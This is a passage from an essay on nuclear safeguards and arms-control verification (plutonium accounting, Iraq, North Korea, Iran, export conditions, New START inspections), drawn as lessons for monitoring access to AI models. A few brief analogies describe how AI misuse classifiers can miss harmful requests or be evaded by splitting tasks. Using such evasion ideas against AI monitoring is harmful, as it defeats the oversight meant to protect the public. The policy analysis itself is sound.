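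The deadlines depend on how long a well-prepared government would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks for plutonium oxide, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors aim to detect the sudden loss of a significant quantity within one month for separated plutonium or fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for material in used fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

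Inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still detect a theft too late. A government with its workshop ready could turn stolen plutonium oxide into metal parts in a week, up to three weeks before inspectors noticed the loss. It would still have to assemble the bomb, but other governments might have too little time left to stop it, and the monitoring would then fail Nitze's test of effective verification.

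### Keeping the books on plutonium

Accounting is hardest at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used reactor fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. The government first declares the plant's design and divides the plant into areas, each with its own account. When fuel arrives, the operator can only estimate its plutonium content from its time in the reactor. After dissolving the fuel, the operator measures the plutonium using the volume of liquid in a tank and the concentration in a sample. From then on the operator records what enters, what leaves and what goes to waste.

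Inspectors audit these records and take their own measurements, because a government diverting plutonium would also falsify its records. It might overstate the waste, replace real fuel rods with dummies, or borrow material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

Seals and cameras cover the time when no inspector is present. If the seal on a container is intact, inspectors can rely on their earlier measurement. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal is broken or a recording has a gap, inspectors must measure the material again, although neither proves that anyone took anything.

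About once a year the operator stops work, cleans out the equipment and measures everything in the plant. The account then gives a balance called material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = (opening inventory + additions − removals) − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, takes in 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg. It should have 600 kg left. If the operator finds only 560 kg, then 40 kg, or five significant quantities, is unaccounted for. In a store of fuel rods, the difference between the records and the count should be exactly zero, since inspectors can count the rods. A plant that handles liquids and powders almost never balances exactly, because plutonium sticks to pipes and settles in cracks, and every measurement has some error. In some years the plant appears to have gained plutonium.

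### What a one per cent error can hide

Shirley Johnson once led the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, a large reprocessing plant in northern Japan, and she used it as an example in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty* (2009). The plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of used fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium. A 1 per cent error in measuring that plutonium would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

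The IAEA's outside advisers recommend a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate below 5 per cent. If 80 kg is the standard deviation (the typical size of the error), inspectors can keep false alarms down to 5 per cent only by ignoring any measured shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kg. The real loss must be twice as large, about 263 kg, for the measured shortfall to exceed that threshold 95 per cent of the time, and 263 kg is enough for more than 30 bombs. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) gives 246 kg for a plant of the same nominal capacity.

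Someone who took 8 kg would trigger this alarm about 6 times in 100, barely more often than an honest operator would. Inspectors could set the alarm low enough to catch 8 kg 95 times in 100, but it would then go off in about 94 of every 100 years in which nothing was missing. Kuperman and colleagues point out that frequent false alarms may lead operators to ignore the alarm or switch it off.

Measurement error is a percentage of the plutonium a plant handles, so the amount it can hide grows with the size of the plant. The IAEA therefore adopted a weaker goal based on what its instruments could realistically detect. Setting goals this way is dangerous for anyone applying the access rule. If an AI company's classifiers miss a constant share of harmful requests, the number they miss grows with the company's traffic. The company could define significant misuse as whatever its classifiers can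 catch, which would appear to solve the problem without stopping any more harmful requests.

Calculating the plutonium balance more often would help detect a sudden theft. With 50 balances a year, each would cover 160 kg of plutonium and have an error of 1.6 kg, so the loss of about 5 kg in one week would stand out (ignoring the error in measuring what is inside the equipment). In 1990 Marvin Miller of MIT showed that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt loss of 8 kg. But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so operators have to estimate the plutonium inside running equipment instead. One system for doing this at Rokkasho had an error of 6 per cent. A thief could also take 160 grams a week, a tenth of the typical weekly error, and have a significant quantity after 50 weeks.

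Real plants have lost track of large amounts of plutonium. By 1994 about 69 kg was unaccounted for at a fuel factory in Tokai, Japan. The operator believed it was dust stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium, but measurements through the walls were too imprecise for the IAEA to rule out the loss of a bomb's worth. The operator refused to cut the boxes open until a campaign group in Washington made the discrepancy public. After more than two years and $100 million, the operator had reduced the unaccounted amount to under 10 kg. At the British reprocessing plant THORP, a pipe leaked 83 cubic metres of solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The plant's accountants noticed the first sign eight months after the leak began, and finding it took another month.

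Inspectors need cameras and seals as well as accounts because of such cases. A camera can show whether anyone diverted used fuel before the plant measured it, and a seal can show whether anyone drew liquid from a tank. But a reprocessing plant has far too many pipes, valves and pumps to seal or film them all. Johnson recommended adding random inspections at short notice.

Kuperman and colleagues conclude that countries should not build or expand such plants until safeguards improve. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim that accounting alone cannot detect the loss of one bomb's worth from a large plant in time. None of their examples showed that anyone had stolen plutonium, and the 6 per cent figure does not account for the guards and cameras a thief would also have to get past. There were only about 25 fuel-cycle plants in the world when they wrote, and at ordinary power stations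 inspectors can mostly count fuel assemblies.

Rokkasho has yet to open. Its owner has postponed completion 27 times, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026). IPFM's *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) summarises the owner's current plan, which is to extract 3.2 tonnes of plutonium a year from fiscal 2030. At that rate, the same 1 per cent error would be 32 kg, and inspectors could reliably detect a loss only if it reached about 105 kg, or 13 significant quantities.

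### Iraq's other buildings

This accounting applies to material that a government has declared. Iraq had a safeguards agreement from 1972, and about every six months inspectors checked the reactor fuel at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, near Baghdad. They visited the few buildings where Iraq had declared material and found all of it in place.

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to inspect anywhere in the country. Inspectors found that Iraqi scientists had been working on uranium enrichment for years, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha, and had been installing production equipment at Tarmiya, an undeclared site. In June 1991 Iraqi soldiers fired over the heads of inspectors who were photographing lorries loaded with enrichment equipment. Iraq had also secretly made a few grams of plutonium, using a reactor that the inspectors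 visited.

Safeguards did slow the Iraqi programme. The declared reactor fuel contained enough highly enriched uranium for roughly one bomb, but for years Iraq left it alone and spent its money on secret enrichment, which had not produced enough for a weapon by 1991. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq stopped worrying about being caught and began a crash programme to extract the uranium from the safeguarded fuel between inspections. Inspectors still found the fuel intact that November, and American bombing interrupted the work in January. The IAEA learned of the plan only in 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected. Safeguards had deterred Iraq while it wanted to avoid a confrontation, but once it no longer did, inspections every six months were too infrequent.

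### The age of North Korea's plutonium

The inspectors found evidence of cheating at a declared plant in North Korea. In May 1992 the government reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces at its reprocessing plant in Yongbyon and sent the dust for analysis.

Analysts could date the dust because plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.35 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none. Just under 5 per cent of the plutonium-241 decays in the first year, and the ratio of americium to plutonium-241 shows how long ago the plutonium was separated. The samples indicated at least three separations, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. They could not show how much plutonium North Korea had made, and the undeclared amount might have been grams or kilograms.

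American satellite pictures showed two places near North Korea's Yongbyon reprocessing plant that looked like hidden stores of nuclear waste. The waste might have revealed how much plutonium the country had produced. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, which can go beyond declared sites. It had never before tried to carry one out against a government's wishes. North Korea refused, and in March announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April.

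Technically, this was a success. The inspectors exposed a false declaration within a year of receiving it, and more than 13 years before North Korea's first nuclear test. The response was much less successful. The IAEA cannot punish anyone, and the Security Council only asked North Korea to cooperate. A 1994 deal with the United States froze the plant until 2002, but then the freeze collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

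### What the Additional Protocol changed

The 1972 agreement already obliged the IAEA to ensure that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, whether or not the government had declared it. But inspectors had little information about anything undeclared and few ways to look for it. In 1993 the IAEA began a reform programme that led to the Model Additional Protocol of 1997, a supplement each country can choose to accept.

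A country that accepts the protocol must declare its uranium mines, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its factories for enrichment equipment, and its trade in certain goods, as well as its nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take samples. If they are already at a nuclear site, they can ask to see another building there with as little as two hours' notice. With these powers, inspectors at Tuwaitha could have asked to see the buildings next to the ones they were inspecting.

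The IAEA says that it now verifies whether declarations are complete as well as whether they are correct. Inspectors can check correctness by sampling. Suppose a government declares 1,000 sealed containers and has secretly emptied 10. Inspectors who open 260 at random have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one empty container, and they can calculate this in advance. Extra inspectors cannot make sampling work for a secret plant, because there is no list to sample from. The chance of finding the plant depends on satellite pictures, trade records, stray particles and informers, and nobody can calculate it reliably.

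Samples can also mislead. In 2003 inspectors in Iran found particles of highly enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. They took about two years to conclude that most of the particles had probably come into the country on second-hand parts from Pakistan for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium. Inspectors had good reason to investigate the particles, but a government that acted on them at once might have been responding to a false alarm.

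If the IAEA has examined everything it knows about a country with an Additional Protocol and found no sign of diversion or undeclared activity, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The IAEA calls this the "broader conclusion" and first drew it in 1999. Because the conclusion rests on an absence of evidence, it is only as reliable as the search. The IAEA may then reduce inspections at some declared plants, reasoning that a government which had diverted material would need a secret plant to turn it into a weapon. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes the IAEA would find the secret plant and that the government could not send the material abroad. They are right that reducing inspections at declared plants weakens the better-understood check by relying on a less certain one, the search for secret plants.

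The agreements also leave some lawful activities unmonitored. A country may take material out of safeguards for a military use other than explosives, such as fuelling a submarine, if it first informs the IAEA and arranges for safeguards to resume afterwards. Outsiders see little of how AI companies use their own models internally, and the companies generally do not have even those obligations.

### Iran, with and without monitoring

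In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed nuclear sites that Iran had not declared and inspectors had not found (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). Inspectors then found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. After years of sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its enrichment and accept much closer monitoring in exchange for relief. It applied the Additional Protocol provisionally, and the IAEA also monitored its uranium production and the workshops that made centrifuge parts.

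The limits on enrichment were partly meant to give inspectors time. Kuperman and colleagues cite estimates from 2012 that Iran would need two to four months to make one significant quantity of weapon-grade uranium at its largest plant. Inspectors were visiting about every two weeks, so they would probably have noticed. But one study calculated that with twelve times as many centrifuges, Iran could have made that amount in two weeks. The same inspection schedule would then have been too slow.

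Small discrepancies were harder to interpret. In 2011 inspectors found 19.8 kg less natural uranium at an Iranian laboratory than its records showed. Kuperman and colleagues present this as a suspected diversion, but the IAEA's "significant quantity" of natural uranium is 10 tonnes, about 500 times as much. The discrepancy mattered because the uranium came from old conversion experiments, from which inspectors might have learned something about Iran's past intentions.

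The United States left the 2015 agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran kept to the limits for about a year, then began to exceed them. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and withheld the recordings from some of the IAEA's cameras, and in June 2022 it had many of the cameras removed. The IAEA concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production, among other things. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure the uranium there, but they no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran might have for use elsewhere.

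Inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium when Israel attacked the country on 13 June 2025. The United States joined in, and 12 days of bombing destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that inspectors had been visiting. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent on the day the attack began. That contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. In a report of 1 September 2026, the IAEA said it could not establish the stockpile's current size, composition or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

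The next report, of 13 November, described little progress. Iran had still not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). In March, after a new American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, had said that a significant amount of the most highly enriched uranium was believed to be in tunnels at Isfahan, but the agency could not check. By the November report, 17 months had passed since the agency's last estimate, though its goal for this kind of material is one month.

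An enrichment plant at Isfahan was a particular concern in the report. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June, but the bombing started that day. The IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. Declaring a site is therefore of limited use if nobody can inspect it.

Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not proceed while it was under threat of attack, but that it was committed to resuming safeguards when conditions allowed (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed*, 2026). Iran may well benefit from its enemies' uncertainty about what it still has. But its fear is also plausible, because an inspection report that gives the uranium's location would help anyone planning to bomb it.

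The attacks damaged Iran's declared enrichment capacity much more than sanctions had. They also left inspectors with the possibility that Iran has centrifuges they have not counted and uranium they cannot locate, and a small secret plant would need both. If inspectors return, they can weigh the uranium they find and compare it with the 440.9 kg, though some may be under rubble. They cannot recount any centrifuges they have never seen, so they would have to rely on Iran's own production records.

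## Nuclear exports on condition of inspection

Most countries with nuclear reactors bought their first one from abroad, so the seller could set conditions before the buyer had anything to misuse. Since the 1970s, the main condition has been that the buyer accept inspection. Nuclear exports are the closest historical parallel to the access rule, because suppliers have offered or refused a dual-use capability based on whether anyone could check how the buyer used it.

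### A reactor supplied on a promise

In April 1956 Canada agreed to give India a research reactor as development aid. Canada would also train Indian staff, and India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, according to the summary in Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956). The United States supplied the heavy water the reactor needed to sustain a chain reaction, and received a similar promise. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up in July 1960. The IAEA did not yet exist when Canada made the agreement, and its inspectors never gained access to CIRUS.

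CIRUS was well suited to a small weapons programme. A reactor of this kind makes roughly a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of heat. Running at 40 megawatts for 250 days a year, CIRUS would make about 10 kg a year, slightly more than the IAEA's significant quantity. India built its own plant nearby to extract the plutonium.

The suppliers had years of warning. In 1968 Canadian officials found signs that India might be developing a nuclear device, according to the National Security Archive, and India insisted that "peaceful purposes" included peaceful explosions. In 1970 the United States told India in writing that it rejected this reading for plutonium from the CIRUS reactor. The State Department's *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, a cable sent after the test, also cites a 1972 Canadian opinion that India could easily divert enough material for a first device and pass it off as scrap or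 processing losses. But India already had the reactor, and on 18 May 1974 it exploded a device of at most 8 to 10 kilotons under the Rajasthan desert and called it peaceful. Foreign Policy's *Dateline New Delhi* (1986) describes India as the first country to explode a bomb made from materials imported for peaceful use.

American officials were slow to admit their own part. In *Cirus Reactor's Role in a U.S.-India Nuclear Agreement*, a drafter of nuclear legislation recalls that an official told him after the test, "This is a Canadian problem, not ours." It took the drafter two years to learn that this was false.

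Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but this affected only future supplies. CIRUS ran until 2010. In 1985 India also started up a larger reactor of its own, based on the CIRUS design, that became its main source of weapons plutonium.

### The rules that followed

The main exporters, including the Soviet Union, who became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common guidelines in 1978. A buyer had to accept IAEA safeguards on listed exports, promise not to use them for any nuclear explosive, and get the supplier's consent before passing on sensitive items. The words "any nuclear explosive" closed the loophole India had used. If the buyer copied an imported enrichment or reprocessing plant, the copy also had to come under safeguards.

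These safeguards applied only to the exported item, so a country could run an inspected power station alongside an uninspected weapons reactor. India already did this, with inspectors visiting its American-built power station at Tarapur but not its CIRUS reactor.

The US Congress went further in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of March 1978. It required countries without recognised nuclear weapons to accept full-scope safeguards, covering all their nuclear activities, before they could buy American reactors or fuel. The law conflicted with an American promise to supply fuel for Tarapur. President Carter approved further shipments in 1980 despite India's refusal of full-scope safeguards. Two years later the Reagan administration arranged for France to supply the fuel instead, with inspections only at Tarapur. India kept its power station running and still did not admit inspectors to CIRUS.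 A supplier that sets a strict condition may lose its customer without changing what the customer does, as long as another supplier asks for less.

The act also tightened section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, which governs American nuclear cooperation agreements. The Arms Control Association (2026) lists nine criteria for a "123 agreement". For example, safeguards on American exports must last forever, and the buyer needs American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material. If the buyer explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement, the United States may demand its exports back. This right is useful for recovering fuel, but it cannot recover what the buyer's engineers have learned.

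The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted full-scope safeguards as a common condition of export in 1992. This closed the gap that France had used at Tarapur, except under existing contracts. The condition would not have stopped Iraq, which had a full-scope agreement and hid its weapons programme. The suppliers therefore also agreed to control machine tools and other industrial goods that a state might buy for a secret weapons programme.

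### Why inspected countries may still be refused

A country that accepts full-scope safeguards is still not entitled to an enrichment or reprocessing plant. In 1976 France agreed to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant under IAEA inspection, but it abandoned the sale two years later under American pressure. Inspectors might have detected a diversion promptly, but they could not have prevented Pakistan from expelling them and keeping the plant.

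The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its final withdrawal in January 2003 and reprocessed fuel that had been under IAEA seal. Supplying a power reactor gives the supplier more leverage, because the reactor needs new fuel every year or two. An enrichment plant reduces that leverage, since its owner can make its own fuel.

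Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes most of the work needed to enrich it for a bomb. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. To raise that share to 5 per cent, the level in ordinary reactor fuel, a plant must remove about 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20 per cent means removing another 105, and reaching 90 per cent, which is weapon-grade, only about 27 more. These figures leave out the uranium-235 lost along the way. In the units engineers use for enrichment work, uranium at 20 per cent has had about nine-tenths of the work needed for 90 per cent. Centrifuges are also easier to hide than reactors, so a country that learns to run an inspected plant may be able to build a secret one.

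The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* concludes that monitoring an enrichment plant is not enough without control over it. In 2011 the Nuclear Suppliers Group made the Additional Protocol, or a regional equivalent, a condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, though its guidelines are not legally binding. The United States had gone further in a 2009 agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which gave up enrichment and reprocessing, a commitment Americans came to call the gold standard. The United States has applied this standard unevenly. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes that the agreement with Vietnam, in force since 2014, did not meet it, while American negotiators insisted on it with Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

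Countries without enrichment plants have a fair complaint. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy, and most of the countries that refuse to share enrichment technology have it themselves or buy from close allies who do. One answer is to sell fuel instead of enrichment plants. The IAEA keeps a reserve of reactor fuel in Kazakhstan for countries whose supply fails for political reasons. Similarly, an AI company that hosts a model can sell its outputs while keeping control of the model, but gives up that control if it lets people download it.

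Suppliers who withhold a capability for this reason apply a stricter test than the access rule as first stated. They ask whether they would detect misuse in time, and also what they could still do if the buyer stopped cooperating the next day.

### The exemption for India

In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade, although it had nuclear weapons and had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Congress changed American law in 2006, and in September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which decides by consensus, exempted India from its demand for full-scope safeguards. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and sign an Additional Protocol. The other eight reactors and India's weapons plants remained closed to inspection. India also promised to close the CIRUS reactor and shut it down in 2010, though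 only after scientists had found a way to use up the fuel, as its director told the Deccan Herald.

Supporters pointed out that 34 years of refusal had not disarmed India. The agreement brought inspectors to more reactors than before, and India, unlike Pakistan, had not spread weapons technology. The Bush administration also wanted a strategic partner in Asia and sales for American companies, but no American company has sold India a reactor since, according to the Arms Control Association.

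Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, whose report Dawn summarised in March 2006, objected that India had cheated on its promise about CIRUS. Other critics feared that the exemption would weaken the case for joining the treaty, since India had gained the main commercial benefit of membership without giving up weapons. China soon agreed to build more reactors for Pakistan, claiming that an older contract allowed it.

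The critics' best technical argument was that India was short of uranium, and running its power stations on imported fuel would let it use its own uranium for weapons. Inspectors could account for every gram of the imports and still miss this effect. Ashley Tellis, also of the Carnegie Endowment, replied that India had enough uranium for a very large arsenal anyway, which makes the effect smaller but does not remove it. AI providers face a similar problem if a criminal group uses a monitored model only for harmless programming and has its own experts do the rest, because the provider would find no misuse in its logs.

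### The Khan network

A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, avoided the suppliers' conditions altogether. While working in the 1970s for a Dutch company involved in Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, he copied centrifuge designs and lists of parts suppliers. He took them to Pakistan in 1975. Export controls then covered complete enrichment plants much better than the pumps, valves and special steel inside them, so Pakistani buyers could order many of the parts separately from European companies.

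Khan later became a supplier. From 1987 his network sold centrifuge technology to Iran, and afterwards to North Korea and Libya, without asking any of them to accept inspection. It made parts in countries such as Malaysia, shipped them through Dubai, and gave Libya drawings of a nuclear weapon.

Western intelligence services had suspected Khan from early on. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time, said decades later that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to leave Khan free so that the agency could watch him. In October 2003, sixteen years after the first sale to Iran, the authorities stopped a ship carrying thousands of centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February. Pakistan pardoned him and never let foreign investigators question him.

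The Khan network's success is evidence against relying on export conditions alone, but it also shows why suppliers guarded enrichment technology so closely. One employee with a few files was enough to start the spread. Once the designs were in Pakistan, their original owners could not inspect how they were used or stop Khan from selling them to others.

### The Saudi agreement of 2026

The 123 agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 drops the usual American demands that a partner adopt the Additional Protocol and forgo uranium enrichment. Saudi Arabia may enrich uranium only after the two governments complete a two-year study and agree in writing. The initial limit would be 5 per cent, and it could rise to 20 per cent after a second study.

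*Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026) describes one option, a "black box" enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia that Americans would build and operate so that Saudis never had direct access to the centrifuge technology. The plant would resemble a hosted AI model, except that it would stand on land the customer's army controls. The Arms Control Association warns that a Saudi government could seize the plant, and that information might leak out long before then. The United States has never supplied enrichment technology under a nuclear cooperation agreement. If the study goes against enrichment, Saudi Arabia may pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Davenport cites.

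The inspection terms are stricter than ordinary safeguards only at sites where the two countries cooperate, which IAEA inspectors could visit at the same short notice as under the Additional Protocol. Ordinary safeguards would still apply to Saudi Arabia's other nuclear material, and in 2024 the kingdom gave up a special protocol for countries with very little of it (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Arms Control Association reads the terms as giving inspectors no right to visit undeclared sites. Inspectors would then have good access only to buildings Americans already knew about, which was roughly the problem at Tuwaitha.

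This matters more because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran developed a bomb, Saudi Arabia would follow "as soon as possible". The administration's assessment acknowledged such statements but weighed them against the kingdom's repeated commitments to the treaty.

Defenders of the agreement say that Russia or China would otherwise supply Saudi Arabia with fewer conditions. The Arms Control Association doubts this, because neither has sold the kingdom enrichment technology so far and Russia makes money by supplying fuel for the reactors it builds. France's role at Tarapur shows that the worry is reasonable in general. But a supplier that loosens its terms to keep one customer makes it harder to hold its other customers to theirs. The Emirates' agreement, for example, lets them seek revision if a neighbour gets more permissive terms (Carnegie Endowment, 2026).

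On 1 December, Senate opponents of the agreement expected a vote within days on a resolution to block it, but Zengerle (2026), in *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, thought the resolution unlikely to pass both chambers. AGSI (2026), in *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, expected the agreement to enter into force later that month. President Trump has said the agreement also depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, but its text contains no such condition.

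### Whether the condition worked

Some scholars think suppliers should have worried about ordinary reactors too. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received civilian help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced military threats. Fuhrmann argues that civilian projects make a weapons programme cheaper to attempt by training people and providing equipment. Civilian projects can also provide cover. An opinion article in The Hill says Iran used its inspected power reactor at Bushehr as a front for buying weapons-related goods.

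The statistics may partly reflect what the buyers already wanted, since a government interested in a bomb has an extra reason to ask for civilian help. Matthew Kroenig, another political scientist, found that the danger came from sensitive help, such as enrichment and reprocessing technology. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons, because they attract foreign scrutiny and give the country more to lose from sanctions.

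Fuhrmann's evidence is strongest against aid with weak conditions. Most of the years it covers predate 1992, when suppliers began requiring full-scope safeguards, so it applies less to exports under the later rules. Miller's argument also depends on the conditions attached to exports, because a supplier can threaten to stop deliveries only while the customer still needs them.

Taiwan bought a 40-megawatt reactor from Canada of much the same design as India's, but Taiwan's was under IAEA inspection. In the 1970s the United States made Taiwan give up its work on reprocessing, but Taiwan continued secret weapons research. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been informing the CIA left for the United States, and American officials then forced Taiwan to shut the reactor down. Inspection had made the plutonium harder to use, but it took an informant to reveal the programme,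 and Taiwan gave way because it depended on the United States for reactor fuel and military protection.

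## New START and the counting of deployed warheads

Conditions on nuclear exports bind only one side, since the buyer of a reactor does not get to inspect the seller. The United States and Russia inspected each other as equals. Their last nuclear treaty, New START, took effect on 5 February 2011 and expired exactly 15 years later. It limited strategic weapons, the long-range ones with which each country could strike the other's territory. Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022) gives the three limits for each side:

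- 1,550 deployed warheads
- 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers
- 800 missile launchers and heavy bombers, including those not in use

Both countries met these limits by the deadline of February 2018. Satellites could help check the second and third, because silos, submarines and bombers are large. The first was harder, because satellite images cannot show how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone.

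### Choosing what to count

Earlier treaties had mostly avoided the problem. Under the START treaty of 1991, each side counted the other's launchers and multiplied by an agreed number of warheads for each type of missile, usually the largest number the owner had tested on it. Fifty missiles of a type tested with ten warheads counted as 500 warheads, even if each carried only six. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but did not define them. The United States counted bomber weapons stored at bomber bases, while Russia did not count its own.

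New START counted the reentry vehicles actually on each missile. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. The treaty counted each one as a nuclear warhead, even if it held a conventional explosive. Inspectors therefore only had to count cones, which is easy, and did not have to measure secret weapons to prove what was inside.

Bombers needed a different rule because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on them from day to day, and an inspector would have found none to count. The negotiators counted each nuclear bomber as one warhead, though some can carry 16 or more weapons. Fifty such bombers would count as 50 warheads but could carry 800, more than half the treaty's limit. The negotiators accepted this partly because bombers take hours to reach their targets and are poorly suited to a surprise attack.

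The treaty set no limit on warheads in storage, which inspectors had no agreed way to count. It also left out short-range weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States. The Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* cites an American admiral's figure of up to 2,000 Russian warheads for these weapons and an outside estimate of 1,477. Russia could have complied with the treaty's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads while owning more than twice that many in total.

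### Serial numbers and satellites

Every six months the two governments exchanged figures on their forces. They also kept a shared database of the location of each missile, launcher and bomber, and notified each other when they moved one between declared sites. They had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a solid-fuel missile left the factory.

Each missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, which the owner could not change. The identifiers made it riskier to keep hidden missiles. Inspectors who found a missile at a base where the database did not list it could be sure of a violation without counting the rest of the force. A cheating country could paint the same number on two missiles, but it would then have to keep the second away from inspectors and satellites permanently.

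Each side let the other monitor it by satellite without interference. The two sides could also share data from up to five missile flight tests a year. In practice they shared data from one, and they did not need this data to check any of the limits.

New START dropped some of the monitoring in the first START treaty. American inspectors no longer lived outside the Russian missile factory at Votkinsk, where one of them had found the work "very monotonous" because months could pass without a missile to inspect. The Congressional Research Service thought a secret stockpile unlikely, since Russia was adding fewer than ten missiles a year, compared with dozens in the 1980s. The first treaty had also allowed short-notice inspections of suspicious activity, as Wasil and colleagues note. New START inspectors could visit only declared and formerly declared sites, so the United States had to rely on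 satellites and spies to find any site Russia had never declared.

### Inspecting one missile

Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Up to ten could be Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight could be Type Two, at places such as storage sites, repair shops and test ranges.

The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* sets out the rules for an American team counting the warheads on a Russian missile in a silo. The team landed at an agreed airport and had up to four hours to name the base it wanted to visit. Russia then had one hour to impose restrictions at the base. Nobody could take a missile or a large container away, open a closed silo, or begin adding or removing reentry vehicles.

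At the base, the Russians told the American inspectors how many warheads each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile to check. Because the Russians had to give all the numbers first, they risked being caught if any of them was false.

The inspectors used a satellite receiver to check that they were at the right silo. Russia supplied the receiver, but the inspectors had tested it at known locations and sealed it in its case. Its reading had to match the declared position to within 12 seconds of arc, or about 370 metres of latitude.

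The inspectors watched the silo door open, normally from within 50 metres. If the Russians removed the front section, which holds the reentry vehicles, each inspector could look into the silo for up to three minutes to confirm that the whole section was gone. The team then followed the vehicle that carried the section to the viewing site. They searched the room there for spare reentry vehicles before the Russians began work, and watched or sealed the exits.

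The Russians prepared the front section out of the inspectors' sight and could put a cover over each reentry vehicle. The covers could hide the vehicles' design but could not make the vehicles harder to count. Each inspector then had up to 15 minutes to look from no more than five metres away. If the Russians had declared four warheads, the inspectors should have seen four reentry vehicles. Afterwards the inspectors searched the room again, in case someone had removed a fifth warhead.

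Some missiles also carry objects that are not warheads. The inspectors could ask for proof, and the Russians could choose to provide it with a neutron detector, since the plutonium in a warhead emits neutrons. They first measured the natural background at least 50 metres away. An object passed if its average reading was no higher than:

background + 4 × √background

With a background of 100 counts, the threshold was 140, which is four standard deviations of 10 counts above the background. If the counts vary only by chance, a non-nuclear object would exceed the threshold about 3 times in 100,000. The inspectors could choose where on the object to measure, but they had no right to use the detector to find out what was in a covered reentry vehicle.

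These rules gave the host a great deal of control. It took any photographs itself, and it could confiscate equipment it thought could do more than the inspection required. American officials had reason to accept this, because Russian inspectors worked under the same rules at American bases, and any right to look more closely would have applied to both sides.

### What ten inspections can find

A team could count the warheads on only one missile per inspection. How much this revealed about the rest of the force depended on how many missiles carried too many warheads. If the share of overloaded missiles is f, and inspectors choose n missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one overloaded missile is:

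1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

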